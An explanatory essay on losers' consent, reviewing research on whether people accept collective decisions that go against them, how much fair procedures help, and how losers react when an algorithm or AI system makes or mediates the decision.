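# Whether people accept losing a collective decision made or mediated by AI

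## What it means to lose a collective decision and accept it

Losers' consent is the willingness of people whose preferred option lost to treat the decision as binding. Political scientists developed the idea for elections, since a government can hardly govern unless most of the people who voted against it accept the result. It also applies to smaller decisions that bind everyone, such as a council's tax rate or the site of a new landfill. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now collect and summarise opinions before people make such decisions, and researchers have also tested how people respond when an algorithm picks the outcome.

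Suppose a city sets aside €23 million for local projects. Residents of all five districts propose projects and mark the ones they like best, and an AI system then picks eleven that fit the budget. The eastern district, whose residents had asked for a safer crossing outside the primary school and a new roof for the market hall, gets none.

Most of this is ordinary. More than 7,000 cities let residents choose how to spend part of the public budget (Frederick 2026, *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*). The AI system also has a precedent, though in a simulation. In July 2023, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo had about 3,000 Spanish respondents choose up to three projects within a €23 million budget (*Either I win or nobody wins*). They then told respondents which projects had won and whether these had been chosen by popular vote, with or without a display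 of arguments, or by a transparent or opaque algorithm. In each group, the winning projects matched the choices of half the respondents. The other half were in roughly the eastern district's position, except that no real crossing was at stake.

The eastern residents have low outcome favourability, which is the degree to which a decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason for wanting it. A mother who wants the crossing for her own children has lost, and so has a childless man across town who thinks the poorest district should come first. Both may still think the city decided fairly. This judgement of the process, apart from its result, is called procedural fairness. Much of the research on it concerns voice, the chance to state one's view before or after a decision. Perceived legitimacy is the broader belief that the decision-maker had the right to decide and did so properly.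 Someone can think the algorithm chose carefully and even-handedly and still deny that a machine has the right to spend public money.

If the east loses again next year and the year after because its residents consistently want different things from the majority, they are a persistent minority. They are then being asked to accept repeated losses rather than one bad result.

### Four things that pass for acceptance

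Researchers have used "acceptance" to mean liking the result, thinking the procedure fair, complying with the decision, and continuing to support the institution behind it. In the strict sense, decision acceptance is the stated or actual willingness to go along with one particular decision, so it is closest to compliance.

The Spanish simulation relied on satisfaction questions, which measure whether people like a decision. They are a poor guide to consent, because a dissatisfied person may still accept the decision, and dissatisfied people are the ones whose consent is in question. Some scales make the problem worse by combining acceptance with satisfaction. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about a European Union budget set by politicians, by an algorithm or by both together. One measure averaged responses to three statements: that the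 respondent accepts the decision, agrees with it and is satisfied by it. An eastern resident who answered 5, 1 and 1 on the five-point scale would average 2.3 and look like someone who rejects the decision, even though she accepts it. The paper itself confuses the two ideas, calling this measure "decision favorability" in one place and "decision acceptance" in another.

Researchers usually measure procedural fairness by asking people to rate how fairly the matter was handled, often on a seven-point scale. Losers tend to rate the same procedure lower than winners do, so a low rating partly reflects disappointment. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, interviewed people after an experiment on workplace policies. One of them tied feeling heard directly to the result, saying that when a decision went the right way, "they must have listened".

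Compliance is harder to observe. Surveys can only record whether people expect to comply, and a single question often covers both accepting and complying. A Norwegian experiment on what losing politicians say measured the two separately. Among losers who saw no politician's message, willingness to accept averaged 4.31 and compliance averaged 4.46, according to the supplement, *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*. These averages are close, so respondents may see little difference between accepting and complying.

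Stated acceptance or refusal means more when acting on it requires some sacrifice, so appeals, protest and exit are also worth counting, though all three are ambiguous. A resident who appeals rejects the result but relies on the institution to correct it, so a rise in appeals could be a sign of trust. A lack of protest could mean that the losers consent, that they have given up, or that they were busy. Exit can mean moving away, but in a budget process it more often means not taking part the next year. Budget decisions also leave losers with very little to comply with. A crossing that loses the vote stays unbuilt whether or not its supporters consent, whereas a ban or a tax needs the losers' cooperation every day.

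Support for the institution covers trust in the council, satisfaction with democracy and similar attitudes that outlast a single decision. In *Organizing consent*, Grimes (2006) repeatedly surveyed the same people during a large land-use dispute. She treated trust in the authority and willingness to accept its decision as two separate forms of legitimacy. Judgements of procedural fairness mattered for both, but the two are not interchangeable. The eastern residents might accept this year's budget and still trust the council less, or contest the budget because they trust the council to listen.

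In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people's trust in a decision process rose about twice as much as their willingness to abide by the decision. The 181 participants voted on three proposals, among them a $30 minimum wage, and all of them then saw decisions that went against their votes. Some had first explored a display of other participants, with recordings of their experiences and an AI system's prediction of where each one stood. The display raised understanding of the decision by 0.77 standard deviations and trust in the process by 0.71. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34 and the sense of having been heard by 0.29, and the margins of error for these two effects extended almost to zero. Support for the policies themselves barely changed.

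Measures can also differ in the opposite direction, since someone who dislikes government by algorithm in principle may not mind it much when it funds the project they wanted. In *Do we want to be governed by algorithms?*, a second report on the Spanish survey, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo found that respondents ranked AI last as a way of making public decisions, behind elected representatives, experts and citizen participation. Yet in the same survey's simulated budget, respondents' satisfaction depended mainly on whether their projects had won, both when a vote decided and when an algorithm did.

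### The winner-loser gap in elections

The term became established in political science largely through *Losers' consent* (2005), in which Anderson, Blais and colleagues treated the ability to accept defeat as a central requirement of democracy. They argued that because winners have an obvious motive to support the system that put them in office, its stability depends on the losers, who have just had a reason to doubt it.

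The basic finding is a winner-loser gap, a difference in acceptance or trust between those who got their way and those who did not. If 60 per cent of the governing party's voters trust parliament and 45 per cent of the opposition's do, the gap is 15 points. *Losers' Consent*, a project summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a comparison of 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, using survey data from 1999 and 2000. Losers showed less support than winners on every dimension, including belief in the core principles of democracy. The researchers argue that losing does more damage in new democracies, where losers have not yet learned to lose. However, voters for the former ruling Communist parties, who had lost more than anyone, were at least as confident in parliament as other voters, perhaps because their parties could keep pursuing their aims there.

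The pattern also appears outside Europe. Moehler (2005), in *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged*, analysed answers from more than 20,000 people in 12 African countries. Losers were less likely than winners to trust political institutions, to consent to government authority and to feel that voting matters.

The gap in trust between winners and losers may come as much from winners whose trust rose after the election as from losers whose trust fell, and people who already distrust politics may be drawn to parties that lose. A narrow gap doesn't prove consent either, since winners and losers can hold an institution in equal contempt. The surveys do establish that losing and lower support go together across very different countries. Most of these systems carried on regardless, so losers can think less of an institution and still obey it.

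### What the AI does, and whom the decision binds

In the invented city the AI system selects the projects, so the budget is an AI-made decision. In an AI-mediated decision people make the choice, and AI gathers, summarises, predicts or moderates their views. The city could instead have used a tool like the one described in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026), which helps residents draft projects together and understand the ones on offer. AI can also help organisers, who may receive more proposals than they can manage. *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the text of proposals and anonymous records of past votes to predict which proposals are likely to win funding.

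Mediation can also harm losers. If organisers used such a forecast to decide which proposals deserved their attention, the market roof could be eliminated before anyone voted. The distinction between mediating a decision and making it is also less clear when an AI system drafts the whole budget and politicians approve it, as in one of the arrangements that Starke and Lünich tested. The politicians formally decide, but how much their approval matters depends on how often they change the draft.

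Whether a decision is collective or individual matters at least as much for reading the evidence. A collective decision imposes one outcome on everyone, while an individual decision settles one applicant's loan, job or parole. Chao and Choi (2026) ask their readers to imagine missing a promotion, an individual decision, and report that people accept such news more readily from an AI system than from a manager. A refused candidate can argue that the system got her record wrong, and correcting the error might change only her result. The eastern residents have no such remedy. Paying for their crossing means taking money from a project in another district, so their complaint is about how the city weighs one group's wishes against another's. They can also organise with the neighbours who lost alongside them.

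Much of the research on reactions to AI decisions concerns individuals. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies. Eleven dealt with criminal justice, mainly scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and seven with work, mostly hiring. Other topics included loans, university admissions and the allocation of donations, which was about the closest of the listed topics to a city budget. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants, all about how organisations treat applicants and employees. On average, algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust.

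That pattern, in which people rate a decision as less fair because a machine rather than a person made it, is the human-AI fairness gap. It does not fit easily with the result Chao and Choi report. Even if the findings about job applicants were consistent, they would be only indirect evidence about a district that lost its share of a budget.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a standard

So far, "legitimacy" has referred to people's attitudes. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates this descriptive sense from a prescriptive one. A descriptive claim is about whether citizens regard an exercise of power as rightful, which a survey can test. A prescriptive claim is about whether they have a duty to obey, which a survey can't settle. Philosophers have grounded that duty in consent, fairness or the service a government does its people. The eastern residents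 might go along with a rigged budget or fight a faultless one. There are also political arguments that certain decisions do not deserve the losers' acceptance.

Starke and Lünich use the potentially misleading term "factual" legitimacy for the actual quality of a policy and its results, as opposed to what the public thinks of it. They point out that the public might reject an algorithm even if it produced good decisions by a fair and transparent process.

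Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from the influence people have over a decision, through elections or other participation. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process that turns their input into a decision, including its openness and accountability. Output legitimacy comes from whether the decision solves the problem it was meant to solve. An AI system that picks a city's projects might have high output legitimacy but low input legitimacy if residents cannot tell how their choices affected the outcome.

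In practice people may not value these sources separately. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it as tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations chosen at random, but participants could pay a small sum to switch to a system in which their votes helped to choose the recipient. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. They may have valued input legitimacy, but Engel and his colleagues concluded that they bought influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go. Most participants believed, correctly, that other people would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable.

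## How much a fair procedure can do when the outcome is bad

Procedural fairness theory, also known as procedural justice theory, is the leading theory of how people respond to authority. It holds that people care about how an authority reached its decision as well as what it decided, so they should be more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authority acted fairly. If people instead want influence mainly for the results it brings, a fair procedure should do little to reconcile them to a bad result.

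### What the theory claims

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value fair procedures because these tend to produce fair decisions and may improve their own chances. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in their 1988 book on the subject, put more weight on respect. In their view, an authority that listens to someone before turning her down shows that it regards her as a full member of the group. The two accounts differ over what losers gain. A person who speaks and still loses gains nothing if being heard is only a means to a better result, but she does gain something if it is also a sign of respect.

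Besides voice, researchers have focused on consistency (the absence of systematic bias) and dignity (treatment as a respected member of society). The eastern residents would have all three if the city heard their case for the crossing, judged every district's proposals by the same rules and answered their complaints courteously. Such treatment could matter a great deal, because no government can police everything. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) argue in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that regulation works largely because citizens consent to it out of a sense of obligation and trust in legal authorities.

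The theory has good support where people meet an authority face to face. Grimes (2005), in *Democracy's Infrastructure*, reviews studies in which Tyler and others questioned people before and after they dealt with the police or the courts. Those who felt fairly treated came to see the authorities as more legitimate and were more willing to accept rulings, even after the researchers controlled for earlier attitudes and the outcome. In a Swedish experiment, participants watched films of a civil servant refusing someone further unemployment benefit. When the official followed the rules and responded to the applicant, viewers thought better of both the procedure and the refusal.

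The evidence on distant institutions that decide for everyone was thinner and less consistent than the evidence on individual decisions. In 1994, Tyler found that people were more willing to accept a hypothetical decision by the United States Congress if they had read that its members were open and impartial. But in 1993, Jeffery Mondak told respondents that the Supreme Court used unfair procedures, and their trust in it did not fall.

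The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves the public open to manipulation, since an authority could stage a hearing to win acceptance for a decision that doesn't deserve it.

### Four arrows and one experiment

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) agrees that people value fair procedures and are more willing to accept a result when they see the procedure as fair. But it denies that a democratic government can do much to increase acceptance this way. A government controls the procedure but not what people think of it, and researchers had often used the same words for both. The team surveyed 500 journal articles and found only 52 that reported experiments varying the procedure itself. Three of those measured acceptance of a decision.

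Their model is a diagram with four main arrows. The theory consists of arrow A, which runs from the procedure to procedural fairness (people's judgement of how fair the procedure is), and arrow B, which runs from that judgement to decision acceptance. Arrow C runs from the outcome to procedural fairness, because losers judge the same procedure more harshly than winners do. Arrow D runs from the outcome directly to acceptance.

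A change of procedure affects acceptance by changing how people judge the procedure. Its effect is therefore A, the effect of the procedure on that judgement, multiplied by B, the effect of the judgement on acceptance. If both are between 0 and 1, the product is smaller than either. The outcome affects acceptance both through people's judgement of the procedure (C times B) and directly (D), so its total effect is the sum of the two. The model also includes a direct effect of procedure on acceptance, E, which should be close to zero if the theory is right about how procedures work.

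The first experiment had 312 participants, all adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station. They imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and said which result they preferred. They then read that the decision had gone one way or the other, and that either a referendum or expert administrators had made it. On seven-point scales, they rated how fair things had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. In the analysis, all ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 equals 0.6 of a point on the original scale.

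| Arrow | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Referendum instead of experts | Procedural fairness | 0.285 |
| B | Procedural fairness | Decision acceptance | 0.378 |
| C | Getting the preferred outcome | Procedural fairness | 0.196 |
| D | Getting the preferred outcome | Decision acceptance | 0.323 |
| E | Referendum instead of experts | Decision acceptance | −0.011 |

The total effects follow:

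- Procedure: 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108, and 0.108 − 0.011 = **0.097**
- Outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074, and 0.074 + 0.323 = **0.397**

Holding a referendum instead of letting experts decide raised acceptance by about a tenth of the scale. Getting one's way raised it by four tenths, or 2.4 points on the original scale, which spans six points. On these figures, a loser who had a referendum would still be 0.30 of the scale below a winner whose case the experts decided. The referendum raised acceptance almost entirely by making the decision seem fairer, which fits the theory, but about four fifths of the outcome's effect did not come through perceived fairness.

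The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling. If a reform moved everyone from thinking the procedure completely unfair to thinking it completely fair, A would equal 1 and acceptance would rise by 0.378, slightly less than the value of winning. No real reform comes near an A of 1. The largest improvement in procedural fairness that the team produced in any of its main experiments was 0.285, from the referendum.

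B is the least secure number in the table. The researchers assigned procedures and outcomes at random, but they could not assign opinions about fairness, and people who have decided to accept a result may then call the procedure fair. The team concedes that its one-way arrow from fairness to acceptance is probably too simple. This problem doesn't affect the totals of 0.097 and 0.397, which come only from comparing people who were assigned different procedures or outcomes.

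### Twenty-seven experiments and a national survey

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 such comparisons, 18 with imagined decisions and nine with real ones. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance in all 27, by 0.113 to 0.526. The effect of procedure ranged from −0.041 to 0.175, and they could distinguish it from zero in only seven cases. The simple average across the experiments was 0.33 for outcome and 0.04 for procedure. They describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong as the procedure effect, but it was more than two and a half times as large in 24 of the 27 experiments.

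Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The rest changed details within one kind of procedure, such as whether voting was secret or whether the debate beforehand was calm or spiteful. The gap between fairness and acceptance was especially clear in one of these, where letting people discuss a proposal before experts decided it raised procedural fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. When people were going to vote on the proposal themselves, discussing it first improved neither.

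The effect of a fair procedure came closest to the effect of the outcome when the alternative was clearly unfair. In some classes, the experimenters acted as if they disliked the result of a vote and made the pupils vote again. An honest vote raised acceptance by 0.135 compared with this procedure, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.249. This is one experiment with 210 pupils, but it suggests that an authority may lose more acceptance by breaking the rules than it can gain by improving rules that are already decent.

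The nine experiments with real decisions involved 698 pupils in 33 Swedish high school classes. The researchers gave each class money, the equivalent of $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. Pupils debated the choice, usually for about twenty minutes, and then a procedure randomly assigned to their class settled it. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.39 in the experiments with imagined decisions. The effect may have been smaller because missing a party is easier to accept than a disliked law, or because pupils are more forgiving of classmates they will see the next day. Realism did not increase the effect of procedure, which averaged 0.02.

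Most participants in the main experiments were 16 to 19 years old, so the team added a survey of 1,001 Swedish adults from a randomly recruited panel. It asked about a local ban on begging, then a heated national issue. People rated a referendum 0.123 fairer than a council decision, but it raised acceptance by a negligible 0.024. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. With different questions measuring fairness and acceptance, the effect on acceptance was 0.004 for a referendum and 0.377 for getting the preferred outcome.

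Age is therefore a weak objection to these results, and the choice of procedures is a stronger one. Winning and losing are as far apart as outcomes can be, but a referendum, an elected council and a professional agency are all respectable ways to make a decision in Sweden. Comparing an honest council with a bribed one might produce a very different ratio. The team accordingly claims only that a decent democratic government would gain little acceptance by improving its procedures further. This does not mean that a government could drop fair procedures without harm, and it may owe them to losers whether or not the procedures change anyone's mind.

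The results also don't mean that losers usually refuse to accept decisions. The effects are differences between winners and losers, and a loser can score well below a winner and still be on the accepting side of the scale. Participants also faced no consequences for saying that they accepted or refused.

Fair procedures may help least when the losers care strongly about the issue. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Linda Skitka has argued the same about people with a strong moral conviction about the result. In the Spanish budget simulation, where an algorithm was one of the decision-makers, satisfaction also depended on the outcome.

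### What people will pay for a say

One way to test whether people value a procedure for its own sake is to make them pay for it. The tax experiment that Engel describes did this, but *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) reports more mixed results than his summary does. The 98 participants, nearly all students in Trento, could earn 100 units of experimental money. They owed 30 units in tax but faced no audit or penalty for paying less. The possible recipients of the tax ranged from the Red Cross, which almost everyone found acceptable, to the army and the tax authority, which few did.

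Participants could bid to replace the random choice of recipient with one of three voting systems. One gave everything to the most popular recipient, another split it among the top three, and the third gave each recipient a share in proportion to its support. On average, participants bid between 4.3 and 4.9 units. Average tax payments rose from 4.3 units under the random system to 8.2 when the winner took everything and 11.5 under the proportional split.

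The conclusion that people bought influence mainly for the result rests on which participants offered more for it. Participants named the three recipients they expected to be most popular, and they offered about 1.4 units more for each of the three that they also found acceptable. Someone who found none of them acceptable would have offered about one unit, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

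Engel and colleagues nevertheless report a small independent effect of participation. Their main evidence is that the differences in tax between the systems did not change when they controlled for whether a participant liked the expected favourites. But because every participant made a choice under every system, controlling for a fixed personal trait could not have changed the average differences, whatever motive produced them. A more useful result is that having a say raised tax payments about as much among people who accepted few of the recipients as among people who accepted many. This gives some support to the independent effect, though with 98 participants the estimate is imprecise. Those who disliked most of the recipients still paid less than the others, so participation did not make up for disliking where the money might go.

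Earlier experiments found even less sign of an independent effect. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), Arnesen had members of the public choose between giving a sum of money to charity and raffling it among the participants. He told some of them they would have a say. People who got the result they preferred found it much more acceptable, while having a say generally made no difference.

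*Power to the people?*, a summary of doctoral research on citizen involvement, reports that people were more in favour of holding a referendum if they wanted the policy to change or expected to win. After a Dutch referendum in 2018, however, citizens with populist views were more willing than others to accept the result, even when they had lost. The principle that the public should decide therefore seems to matter to some people even after a defeat.

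### Fairer than what?

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that a process involving citizens should be judged by whether losers think better of it than of a decision by elected representatives, who make most collective decisions. They reject the test of whether losers end up as content as winners, which no procedure is likely to pass. They examined three new Dutch experiments and nine from the Swedish team's data, with 5,352 participants in total. In all twelve, people rated the participatory process as fairer than the representative one, even when the decision went against them.

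In one of the Dutch experiments, participants watched a cartoon about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. In one version, forty residents chosen by lot debated the plan and the council carried out their decision. In the other, the council decided alone. Participants thought the process with the residents' forum was fairer, even though they had no part in either process.

According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, participation raised perceived procedural fairness by 0.07 to 0.27 of the scale, and winning raised it by 0.04 to 0.38. In an experiment about whether to fund police officers or social workers for schoolchildren, the forum raised it by 0.24 and winning by only 0.04. These figures concern arrows A and C. They measure whether losers think the decision is fair, not whether they accept it, so they do not contradict the Swedish team's findings.

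One result in the appendix is more encouraging than the Swedish averages. Among the 1,001 adults asked about begging, a referendum raised procedural fairness by 0.20 for losers but only 0.06 for winners, so the benefit went mainly to the people whose consent was in doubt. The Swedish team estimated arrow B, the effect of fairness on acceptance, at 0.467 in that sample, which would turn the losers' 0.20 into about 0.09 of acceptance. That would be a useful gain, but less than a quarter of the effect of winning. It may also be an overestimate, because the referendum had a slight negative effect on acceptance in the same sample that did not pass through fairness. The other experiments showed no clear sign that participation helped losers more than winners.

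### Small effects over many decisions

Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures might build trust over time, as a government makes many decisions, even if they can't win acceptance for a particular policy. The best test of this is Grimes's study of a land-use dispute over a faster railway along Sweden's west coast. Residents appealed against the routes and refused to give up property. The line should have been finished by the summer of 2000, but less than two thirds of it was.

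Grimes surveyed about 1,000 people in seven communities along the line in both 2000 and 2002. They said how far the Rail Administration, which also funded the research, had explained and justified its choices, and whether they were satisfied with their influence. Because Grimes had each person's earlier answers, she could examine what was associated with changes in trust and acceptance, so a lifelong habit of trusting authorities could not by itself explain the result.

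Grimes found in her dissertation that fairness mattered far more for trust than for acceptance. She reports standardised effects, which make questions with different scales comparable. Seeing the Rail Administration as willing to justify itself had an effect of 0.26 on trust in it, while expecting the railway to be useful had an effect of 0.12. For acceptance of the route, expected usefulness mattered more, with an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for justification and 0.08 for satisfaction with one's influence. Among residents who had never met a railway official, justification had no detectable effect on acceptance.

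These are effects of believing that a procedure is fair. Actually changing a procedure would probably have a smaller effect, because people would first have to come to see the new one as fairer. Kaina (2008), in *Legitimacy, trust and procedural fairness*, objected that trust and legitimacy are separate concepts and that Grimes should not have treated one as a form of the other. This matters because Grimes's strong result is the one about trust.

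A Portuguese experiment points the same way. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, borrowed the Swedish model but measured satisfaction with the mayor instead of acceptance of the decision. Their 939 respondents read about a mayor choosing between restoring old buildings and making public ones accessible to disabled people. Holding an open meeting instead of deciding behind closed doors had an effect of 0.42 on satisfaction, about twice the 0.20 for getting the preferred project. Impartial advice and open records also had larger effects than the outcome. But the unfair procedures were blatantly unfair (in one, the mayor consulted only allies from his own party), and hardly anyone could feel badly wronged by either project. Both features increased the effect of procedure relative to that of the outcome, so the change from acceptance to satisfaction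 can explain only part of the contrast with Sweden.

Small gains in trust add up only if they last. In the railway panel, a person with one more point of trust than another in 2000 had only about 0.4 of a point more in 2002, other things being equal. Noise in the survey answers probably explains some of that narrowing, but the result suggests that an authority must keep renewing the trust it earns. Grimes (2008), in *The Civic Benefits of Imperfect Deliberation*, studied public meetings about a tunnel on the same line. She found that even flawed discussions might do some good, but doubted that the benefits would last.

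Trust also needs to affect what people do. *Voice and Punishment*, a World Bank working paper on an online experiment in 50 countries, reports that people said they were more willing to pay tax when they could tell the government how they wanted it to spend the money. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* describes a field experiment with participatory budgeting that used a harder test, whether people actually paid. Taking part had a lasting positive effect on how legitimate people thought the government was. It did not change tax compliance overall, because compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among everyone else.

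## Whether losers react differently when an AI decides

Giving a decision to an AI system also changes the procedure, and there are two opposing predictions about how losers will react. The first is that they will resent it. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reviews experiments in which people rated algorithms as less fair than humans at tasks that seem to need intuition, and objected to machines making moral decisions even when the result was favourable. The eastern residents might feel that a program should not rank a road using only a line in a spreadsheet. The second prediction is that people accept losing more easily when the decision-maker has no stake in the result. An algorithm has no relatives in the western district and is not seeking election, and in some older experiments people reacted less negatively to unfair treatment when it came from an automated system.

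Both predictions concern the human-AI fairness gap, but averaging winners and losers together can hide how losers react. Suppose winners rate a manager's fairness 6 out of 7 and an AI system's 5, while losers rate the manager 3 and the AI system 4. With equal numbers of winners and losers, both decision-makers average 4.5, so the human-AI fairness gap is zero. But the winner-loser gap is three points under the manager and one point under the AI system. To learn how losers react, an experiment has to vary the outcome as well as the decision-maker, or at least give everyone a bad outcome.

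### Losing to an algorithm or to other people

The Spanish budget simulation varied both. Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo drew respondents aged 18 to 64 from a panel built by random sampling and asked them to imagine that their regional government was running the process. Either a popular vote, with or without a display of arguments, or a transparent or opaque algorithm then made the choice, and respondents rated their satisfaction with the process and its results.

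Whether people won or lost mattered most, and most of the differences between procedures appeared among the losers. Losers were most satisfied when the opaque algorithm had picked the "optimal" projects, and significantly less satisfied under both kinds of vote and under the transparent algorithm.

Losers took defeat better from the opaque algorithm but not from the transparent one, although the transparent one had no more stake in the budget. Having a machine decide is therefore not enough to explain the effect. Like the two votes, the transparent algorithm took everyone's choices into account, so losers in those three groups could see that other people's wishes had beaten theirs, whereas losers under the opaque algorithm could believe that nobody's had. The paper's title, *Either I win or nobody wins*, fits this reading, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two algorithms seem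 to have differed both in how open they were and in whether they counted votes. Testing an opaque algorithm that participants knew counted votes would have helped to separate these two differences.

The conference paper reports the direction of these differences but no group averages or margins of error, so the opaque algorithm might have narrowed the winner-loser gap in satisfaction by half or by a twentieth. Even a large effect would be on losers' satisfaction rather than their consent.

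### Bad news at work

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) describes in full the six experiments, with 2,794 participants, behind Chao and Choi's advice to managers. In one, 177 students at an Asian university imagined a dispute with a fellow intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Losers rated the AI system 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while winners rated the two about equally. Winners rated the manager 1.84 points fairer than losers did, but rated the AI system only 0.89 points fairer.

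An experiment with 421 American adults, this time about a bonus, gave a similar result. Losers rated the AI system 0.53 points fairer than the manager. Losing still affected ratings much more than who decided, with a gap between winners and losers of 2.35 points under the manager and 1.51 under the AI system.

AI may have an advantage in acceptance only when the outcome is very bad. In two more experiments, participants imagined causing an accident while speeding to work to cover a colleague's shift. Being seen as fairer made the AI system's decision more acceptable when the company fired them, but not when it suspended them for three months or let them off. One of these experiments had 638 participants, mostly Europeans and Africans, and a preregistered analysis.

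The evidence on acceptance is less direct than the evidence on fairness. Choi and Chao estimated how much the AI system raised acceptance by seeming fairer, multiplying two effects as the Swedish team did with arrows A and B. In the bonus experiment, their figures imply that each extra point of fairness went with about 0.73 of a point of acceptance. The losers' 0.53-point increase in fairness would then correspond to about 0.4 of a point of acceptance, or 0.06 of the scale. This is close to the average effect of 0.04 that the Swedish team found for changes of procedure. The estimate has the same weakness as arrow B, because people may decide whether to accept a decision before they judge its fairness.

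Chao and Choi go further in their summary for managers, writing that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI. Their experiments measured whether people found the decision acceptable, but didn't give anyone a chance to appeal.

One of the experiments did impose a small real burden. After a practice round of clicking on dots, 218 students were told that either an AI system or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory. All of them had to do five more rounds, however well they had done. Students rated the AI system as fairer than the assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round. They also saw the AI system as less emotional and more objective, but only its perceived lack of emotion helped to explain the link between the AI system, higher fairness ratings and better scores.

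### What a reminder of bias does

In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants imagined that a manager or an AI system had refused them a bonus. Some of those refused by the AI system also read that algorithms can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Choi and Chao conclude that reading this removed the difference in perceived fairness between the AI system and the manager.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The way they coded the three groups means that each coefficient compares a group with the average of all three, and not with the manager. The groups' distances from that average, in points on the fairness scale, were:

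- AI system: +0.14
- AI system with the reminder: +0.01
- Manager: −(0.14 + 0.01) = −0.15

Participants rated the AI system as fairer than the manager, by 0.29 points without the reminder and 0.16 points with it. The reminder may have roughly halved the difference, but the margin of error on each comparison is about 0.2 points, so the ratings from the group that read the reminder can't be reliably distinguished from those of either other group.

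Even without a reminder, the AI system's advantage was 0.29, much smaller than the 0.72 and 0.53 in the earlier experiments. In this experiment, the manager and the AI system worked from the same company manuals. In the earlier ones, the AI system had ten years of data and the manager had ten years of experience, so some of the AI system's apparent fairness may have come from the data.

### Happier losers or less happy winners

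*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found almost the reverse in ten studies of how people reacted when an algorithm or a person accepted or rejected them, for example for a loan or a club membership. Successful applicants reacted less positively to an algorithm than to a person, and the difference was smaller among rejected applicants. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* that rejected customers were equally unhappy with both. The problem arose with good news, although companies had told him they worried about using algorithms for bad news.

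The researchers attribute this to the way people protect their self-esteem. A successful applicant likes to think she earned her place, which is easier to believe if a person chose her. A rejected applicant blames the decision-maker, whether it is a person or an algorithm. In one study, every applicant to a country club was accepted. Applicants felt worse about the club when a robot had reviewed them than when a person named Sam had. Those reviewed by an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam felt about as good about the club as those reviewed by the human Sam.

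These findings conflict less with Choi and Chao's than they seem to. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions as fairer when they benefited from them, but the gap between winners and losers was smaller when an AI system had decided. That gap can narrow because losers are less upset, as Choi and Chao found, or because winners are less pleased, as Yalcin and colleagues found. Only the first would help a city that needs consent, since disappointing the winning districts would not make the east more willing to accept the budget.

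*Fairness Vs. Sociability*, a conference poster presenting an early version of Choi and Chao's research (2021), reported that people responded better to AI than to humans after bad outcomes, because AI seemed fairer, but worse after good ones, because it seemed less sociable. In the later experiments on the internship and the bonus, winners also rated the AI system slightly less fair than the manager, by 0.23 and 0.31 points, but these differences were too small to rule out chance.

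Choi and Chao suggest that the disagreement with earlier research depends on what people stand to lose. Who decides matters most to applicants when they succeed, because they hope to gain something new, and most to employees when they fail, because they already have a position to protect. If so, using AI might help a council more when it closes a library than when it turns down a new crossing. But the distinction doesn't fit all of their own experiments, since a missed bonus is arguably a failure to gain something rather than a loss, and the students clicking on dots had no position to protect.

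### Harsher judgements of AI

*How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) found that people judged AI more harshly than humans for bad outcomes. In the study, 541 American adults read either about a patient who died after brain surgery or about losing a lawsuit against someone who had stolen their life savings. They rated fairness at 2.72 out of 5 on average when the doctor or jury was human and 2.28 when it was an AI robot. But in both stories the AI seems to have made a mistake. A city budget has no correct answer, so people who lose out in one have less reason to call the result a malfunction.

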